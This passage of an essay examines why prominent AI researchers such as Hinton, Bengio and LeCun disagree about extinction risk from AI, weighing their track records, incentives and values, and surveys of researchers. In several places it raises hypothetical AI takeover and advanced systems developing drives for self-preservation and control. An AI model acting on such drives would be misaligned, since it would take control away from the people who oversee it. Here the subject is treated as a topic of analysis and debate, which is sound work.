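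But all four backed the same idea. If 100 scientists, 20 of them good judges, had all bet on neural networks, all 100 would have been right, and still only 20 would be good judges. The four also made separate bets within the field, such as convolutional networks and LSTM, so their success is better evidence of good judgement than in that example, though weaker than four independent successes would be.

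Good judgement about learning algorithms may not carry over to AI risk. Hinton and Bengio consider the danger graver than LeCun and Schmidhuber do, so at least two of the four are wrong about how grave it is.

All four were contrarians, so that can't be why they disagree about AI risk. It might explain why they all state their views so boldly, but testing this would require comparing them with equally eminent scientists who were never in a minority. One is Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and did not build his career on neural networks, yet warned about losing control of AI years before Hinton and Bengio did.

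### Who is dissenting from whom

In 2023 Hinton and Bengio broke with what they and many of their colleagues had believed, but that May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined them in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton had not signed an earlier petition for a six-month pause. He told Sana that he thought a pause would never happen, though he later felt that perhaps he should have signed to make a political point.

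At the time, LeCun was the only one of the three Turing Award winners who thought the fear was absurd. He also opposed AI companies' growing secrecy about their models, and argued that open-source AI was the safest path because anyone could use it to find and fight risks.

By late 2026 the fear had spread further, including inside the laboratories. Constantin reports that Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that staff at the leading laboratories believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. LeCun called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded" and later "crazy". He blamed effective altruism, a movement that has worked extensively on AI risk, for what he called paranoia among laboratory staff.

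LeCun also rejects the industry's main technical approach. He told the *Times* that Silicon Valley has a "herd effect", where everyone has to work on the same thing. Hinton told Sana that the field should go "pretty much all in" on big models trained on text, images and other data. In 2026 LeCun is therefore more of a contrarian than Hinton. But he held much the same view of AI risk in 2019, when Bengio was not yet alarmed, so he can't have adopted it just to disagree with the people who are worried now.

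### Hinton on radiologists

Later forecasts are a better guide to someone's judgement than one famous success. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading images within five years, though he said it might take ten. OncoDaily's *Jensen Huang Delivers a Powerful, Hopeful Answer to Gloomy AI Job Forecasts* reports that the number of radiologists has risen since then. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*, AI is now used in nearly every area of radiology, but radiologists are still in short supply.

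Hinton has admitted that he put too much weight on image analysis. His idea of a radiologist's job came from a former student who interpreted scans and never talked to people.

Huang has made this forecast the centre of his case against Hinton. In May 2026 he was still fairly gentle, saying that people who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to help but that their predictions will backfire (Ma, 2026). In September he told a *New York Times* podcast, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions" (reported by Constantin). Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, quotes him calling predictions of doom "hurtful".

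凤凰网 reports Huang's explanation of what went wrong. Reading scans is one of a radiologist's tasks, but the purpose of the job is to diagnose disease and care for patients. When AI sped up the reading, hospitals could handle more patients and needed more doctors. Huang is right, and Hinton accepts much of his explanation.

Huang is wrong that all of Hinton's predictions have failed, and his own company, Nvidia, has profited greatly from one that came true. In 2009 Hinton told a thousand machine-learning researchers that Nvidia's graphics processors were the future and that they should all buy some. Nvidia did not reply when he then wrote to ask for a free one, but Huang gave him one years later after hearing the story.

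Hinton has also underestimated AI. In 2015 he did not expect it before 2070. He used to think it was a cop-out when his student Ilya Sutskever insisted that bigger networks would work better, but he now says Sutskever was basically right. Since Hinton has erred in both directions, Huang can't assume that the danger is further away than Hinton thinks.

Hinton's forecast about radiologists is still relevant to AI risk. He was broadly right about what machines would be able to do with images but wrong about the effect on hospitals. His warning about extinction relies on the same kind of inference, from what machines will be able to do to what will happen in the world.

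In October Hinton replied that he was warning of a serious risk, not making a prediction. That doesn't fully answer Huang, because 10% is still an estimate and could be much too high. But even if Hinton's record persuaded someone to divide it by ten, few people would get into a car with a 1% chance of rolling over, and Hinton told *The Guardian* that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance." Hinton's mistake about radiologists doesn't give Huang the reason he needs to think that the chance is tiny.

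### LeCun on language models

LeCun's record is harder to judge because his main forecast is conditional. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs." Developers have since done much more than scale up LLMs. Rayan Krishnan, whose company tests AI models, told the *Times* in January 2026 that models can now try many options before settling on an answer, and that progress was not slowing.

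In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that systems which produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". If such a system reached human level, he could still say he had been right about pure LLMs. That would be true but not reassuring, because any danger comes from the systems companies build, whether or not they are pure LLMs.

Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, agrees with LeCun that today's technology does not lead to true intelligence, but adds that LeCun's newer methods are unproven.

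Two of LeCun's forecasts have deadlines. In 2023 he predicted that LLMs of the type then in use would disappear within five years, by June 2028. In an interview published in January 2026, he told Heikkilä that "baby" versions of his own kind of AI would appear within 12 months. That forecast is almost due, but "baby" is vague enough that a small world model from his own group might already count.

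For years LeCun argued that machines should learn by predicting parts of their data, without people labelling it. He expected this to work through video, and spent at least ten years on video prediction, but it succeeded mainly with text. He told Manyika he was surprised that a simple form of prediction worked so well there. He was right about the method but underestimated what it could do with language, which is a reason to be careful about his current forecast of what language models can't do.

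## Other explanations: money, values, family, colleagues and survey evidence

LeCun may underestimate language models because he has spent his career on other methods. But he also spent twelve years at Meta, so a critic could attribute his opinions to his employer instead. To judge an explanation like that, we also need to check what it predicts about the other three men.

### Money and employers

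If money shaped these views, the researchers with the most to gain from selling AI should worry least about its risks. LeCun fits this pattern well, since he worked for a company that was investing heavily in AI and now has his own company, which needs investors. But the incentive to play down risk is less clear than it looks, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned that AI could cause human extinction and have still raised enormous sums.

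Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, which suggests that a job can affect what someone says. It may have less effect on what they believe, since Hinton already worked for Google in 2015, when he told Bostrom that he was in the hopeless camp.

Bengio remained a professor throughout, but co-founded a company, Element AI, in 2016. His incentives now favour alarm, since LawZero would struggle to raise money if nobody feared losing control of AI. Bengio wrote in October 2026 that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work that month, and that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more. But he founded LawZero two years after he became alarmed, so its funding can't have caused his alarm.

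Money explains Schmidhuber's views least well. He has spent most of his career at a research institute and universities, and in 2011 he said that attempts to make all AIs friendly seemed doomed, which someone trying to sell AI would be unlikely to say. By 2018, after he had co-founded the company NNAISENSE, he sounded more reassuring, but he still expected AI to escape human control.

Larger groups provide a better test of whether people simply believe whatever suits their employer. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Few of them would have signed if their views simply followed their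 employers' interests. However, they gave up little by signing, because they asked for the means to slow down rather than a slowdown, and any slowdown would also apply to their employers' rivals.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that academics and people in industry gave the same median chance, 5%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

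### Political and social values

LeCun has long wanted AI research to be open. Giving everyone a powerful model is much easier to defend if the model can't be very dangerous, so his values and his view of the risk support each other. His dislike of effective altruism may also make him less willing to accept arguments from that movement, though he may dislike the movement because he thinks it is wrong about AI.

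Schmidhuber shares LeCun's support for open-source AI and is also calm about AI risk, as this explanation predicts. Hinton fits it less clearly. He moved from the United States to Canada in 1987 partly because he did not want the military to fund his research, and in 2015 his main fear was that governments would use AI to terrorise people. Yet he wants governments to regulate AI, although someone with that fear might be expected to oppose giving them more power over it.

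Bengio fits the values explanation worst, because his values stayed much the same while his view of the risk changed. In 2017 and 2018 he worked on the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for developing AI responsibly. He also wanted laws against discrimination by AI and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He held these views when he still thought losing control of AI was a distant problem.

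Bengio began to doubt one of his values, openness, because he had come to think AI was dangerous. He writes that before 2023 it had never crossed his mind that it might be wrong to put some code in everyone's hands. If his values explained his alarm, the change in values would have come first.

Values have a clearer effect on what people want to do about a risk. Bengio gives the example of the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who disagreed in 1939 about how to treat a possible nuclear chain reaction. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the cautious thing was to play the possibility down, because he was wary of making a claim he couldn't support. Szilard was worried about the consequences of being wrong, so he thought it was more cautious to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions.

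### Age and family

Bengio had a 20-month-old grandchild when he wrote his 2023 essay. He says the child was very present in his thoughts, and that he could not ignore his empathy for the child or for the many other people powerful AI might harm.

Age or family would explain the four men's views if the older men, or those with more family to worry about, were more alarmed. Age doesn't fit, because the two who are alarmed are the oldest, Hinton (born in 1947), and the youngest, Bengio (born in 1964). The birth of Bengio's grandchild doesn't fit the timing either, because the child was nearly a year old when ChatGPT came out and Bengio was still calm then. Love for a child is not evidence of when AI will surpass people, but it may have helped Bengio face a conclusion he had reached for other reasons.

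Hinton fits the family explanation worst. His two children were already adults in 2015, eight years before he raised the alarm.

### Arguments and colleagues

The less worried researchers may not have heard the arguments for AI risk. Bengio's experience gives this explanation some support, since his reading about AI safety in 2023 helped to alarm him. But he says that when he read Russell's *Human Compatible* four years earlier, he understood its argument intellectually without absorbing what it meant for him and his career.

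LeCun has known the arguments for AI risk at least since his 2019 debate with Russell, so unfamiliarity with them is a poor explanation of his views. It is an even worse explanation of Schmidhuber's, because he published a version of the argument in 2003, before most of the people who now fear AI had heard it.

Colleagues can change a researcher's stated views without offering a new argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, write in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* that Hinton's independent estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone is above 50%, compared with the 10% to 20% he usually gives. Hinton has explained that the lower figure takes account of the opinions of other people he knows, so they have lowered his public estimate.

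Hinton influenced Bengio through his argument about digital computers. LeCun fits the explanation from colleagues' influence worst, since the two men who shared his Turing Award both became alarmed about AI in 2023 and he did not. But because Hinton had influenced Bengio, LeCun could reasonably have counted their change of mind as less than two independent pieces of evidence.

### Bengio on his own motives

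In May 2023 the BBC reported that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He denies saying this. He had said that the subject was emotionally difficult for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful.

Bengio writes in his essay that most people want to think they are good and that their work helps others, and that this belief gives them the energy to continue. Scientists find it painful to consider that their work may contribute to something terrible, so they tend to push the thought away or accept a reassuring argument. Before 2023, Bengio was reassured by his long timeline and by the systems in his laboratory, which were too incompetent to seem threatening. It also seemed obvious to him that people would benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. He kept feeling good about his research while "somehow looking the other way."

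Bengio is harder on himself in his October 2026 letter. He writes that he played down his colleagues' warnings and fell into motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so he could keep doing work he loved. He told himself that the risks, if real, were remote, and that other people would find solutions in time. When ChatGPT appeared, he could no longer reconcile these beliefs with what he saw. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened earlier.

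He presents his old beliefs partly as reasonable conclusions from the evidence of the time in the essay, but mainly as excuses in the letter. They could be both. AI systems were incompetent in 2019, but that did not justify leaving the problem to others, especially if human-level AI might be only decades away.

If motivated reasoning explains all four men's views, each should have found a belief that let him keep working. LeCun's confidence in guardrails and Schmidhuber's expectation that AIs will protect people would both do this. Hinton fits this explanation worst, because in 2015 he continued his research without believing that AI would turn out well.

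The same charge applies to people who are worried. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* observed that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, which gives them a strong reason to want to be right. Bengio has devoted himself to reducing the danger since 2023, so it would be painful for him to discover that the danger was small. He acknowledges that he probably still has biases and asks people on both sides, including himself, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

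A bias of this kind can have a large effect even if nobody lies. Suppose four pieces of evidence each double the odds of a catastrophe and four others each halve them, so a neutral reader ends up where he began. A reader who finds excuses to dismiss two of the alarming pieces ends up with a quarter of his original odds, while one who dismisses two of the reassuring pieces ends up with four times his original odds. If these two readers started with the same odds, their odds now differ by a factor of 16.

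Bengio's remedy comes from his research. He compares researchers who commit to one view with models that fit the same data equally well but give different predictions where there is little data. He recommends giving some weight to every view consistent with the facts, as his Predictor is supposed to do with competing hypotheses.

### Disagreement in an immature field

Yudkowsky and Soares think that judging experts' arguments should take priority over explaining why the experts disagree. They attribute the disagreement to AI being an immature field. Experts in a mature field don't normally disagree this much about how a machine will behave.

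They argue that in most fields, immaturity is reassuring. Nobody could build an atomic bomb without understanding it in detail, so while physicists still disagreed about the basic properties of matter, an observer could tell that no bomb was close. AI companies can train powerful systems without understanding how they work, so disagreement among AI researchers doesn't show that such systems are far off.

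This explains well why so much disagreement is possible, but not why Hinton is alarmed and LeCun is calm. In 2019, LeCun also thought the field was immature, but he concluded that it was too early to argue about the safety of superintelligent machines, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it is too early to build them.

### Two pictures of AI

Four people are too few to separate all these explanations, as the example of Canadian universities showed, so surveys of larger groups are useful. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people about AI risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% answered. Two thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics.

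The answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

LeCun is closer to the first cluster, and Hinton and Bengio belong in the second. Schmidhuber fits neither, because he expects AIs to have their own goals but isn't alarmed.

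27% of the respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce AI that is better at research than the best human scientists. This is close to the scientific question on which LeCun and Hinton disagree. But Field identified the clusters from the statements whose answers were most strongly correlated, and this wasn't one of them. People's worry therefore seems less closely related to their opinions about today's methods than to whether they think of AI as a tool or an agent.

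Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety research. Only 21% knew the argument about instrumental subgoals well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think that people exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement.

However, the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Some of the correlation may also come from the safety researchers, who learn these ideas as part of their job and may have chosen the job because they were worried. Few safety researchers answered these questions, probably only seven, since their average scores are all multiples of one seventh.

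Field then tested whether reading would change people's minds by giving each person one of four short passages at random. One was by Russell, and another, for comparison, was a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Five minutes of reading is a weak test of what a book might do, but the result matches Bengio's experience with a whole book in 2019.

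### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a much longer discussion in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe was very unlikely and 11 who were worried. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at the charity Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community.

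For eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, and many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments. By the end, each group could summarise the other's case well. Unfamiliarity with the arguments therefore can't explain most of this disagreement.

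Different expectations about AI's intelligence don't explain the disagreement either. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. Their estimates of risk over the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction or a major fall in population, and the worried group gave 40%.

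The participants also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly. The worried group was struck by how often the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. This group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Another reader of the Institute's summary pointed out that people who predict something unprecedented need longer arguments, because they can't simply point to the past.

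Most of the sceptics were forecasters, not AI researchers, so AI research can't explain most of their views. People without AI research programmes can disagree about AI as sharply as Hinton and LeCun do.

The researchers also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best would close only about 5% of the gap on average. But the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous AI would affect them more than theory would. The break-ins of 2026 are such demonstrations, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

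### AI authors in 2023 and since

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. The typical respondent was therefore more worried than LeCun, who had put the chance below 1%, and usually less worried than Hinton. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

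People who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them little. Thinking about AI might make people worry, or worried people might think about it more. The paper also reports a much larger difference, which must be an error. It states that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but elsewhere it gives the same group's median for that outcome as 5%. If 71% had answered above 10%, the median would be above 10% too.

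Some researchers object to the survey itself. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who fear extinction. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%.

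Refusals like Dietterich's probably didn't change the median much. About 15,700 people did not respond to the survey. Grace mentions a small informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of them stayed away because of their opinions, though she doubts that the figure is so high. If that 10% would all have put the risk below 5%, and the other nonrespondents think like the respondents, the share of everyone invited who put the risk at 5% or more would fall from 58% to about 53%. That is still more than half, so the median would still be at least 5%.

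Question wording is a bigger problem. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events.

AI researchers can also seem much less worried when a survey asks a different question. When another team asked them what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% mentioned existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The two results are compatible, since someone can think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about false information, which is already spreading. Grace points out that only 4% of the people invited to the other team's survey responded, compared with 15% for hers.

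Grace's group repeated its survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but it does not appear to have published them yet. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey by others want to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of Grace's respondents thought slower progress would be best for humanity.

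The rise may be smaller than it looks, because the samples and questions may differ. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, warns that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. But if opinion has moved this far in three years, recent events must have affected the views of many researchers whose speciality stayed the same.

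### A survey by research speciality

The most direct test of whether research shapes opinion would be a survey comparing the views of researchers in different specialities, such as language models, robotics and reinforcement learning, but none appears to have been published. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, polled four groups separately, including people at conferences on general AI and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The groups differ in their interests and fame, but each contains people who use many different methods, so comparing the groups does not compare specialities.

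Grace and colleagues may already have the data to compare risk estimates by research area. They asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in for longest, but used the answers to study the pace of progress in each area. Their published comparisons of risk estimates are by sector (academia or industry), region and how much thought respondents had given the subject, but not by research area.

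Their sample should be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose that 60% of language-model researchers and 40% of robotics researchers consider the danger grave. With only 10 people in each group, a gap of at least 20 percentage points would appear by chance about half the time if speciality made no difference and everyone had a 50% chance of being worried. With 100 people in each group, it would appear less than 1% of the time.

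A survey like this should also ask when people chose their speciality, since some researchers moved into AI safety because they were already worried.
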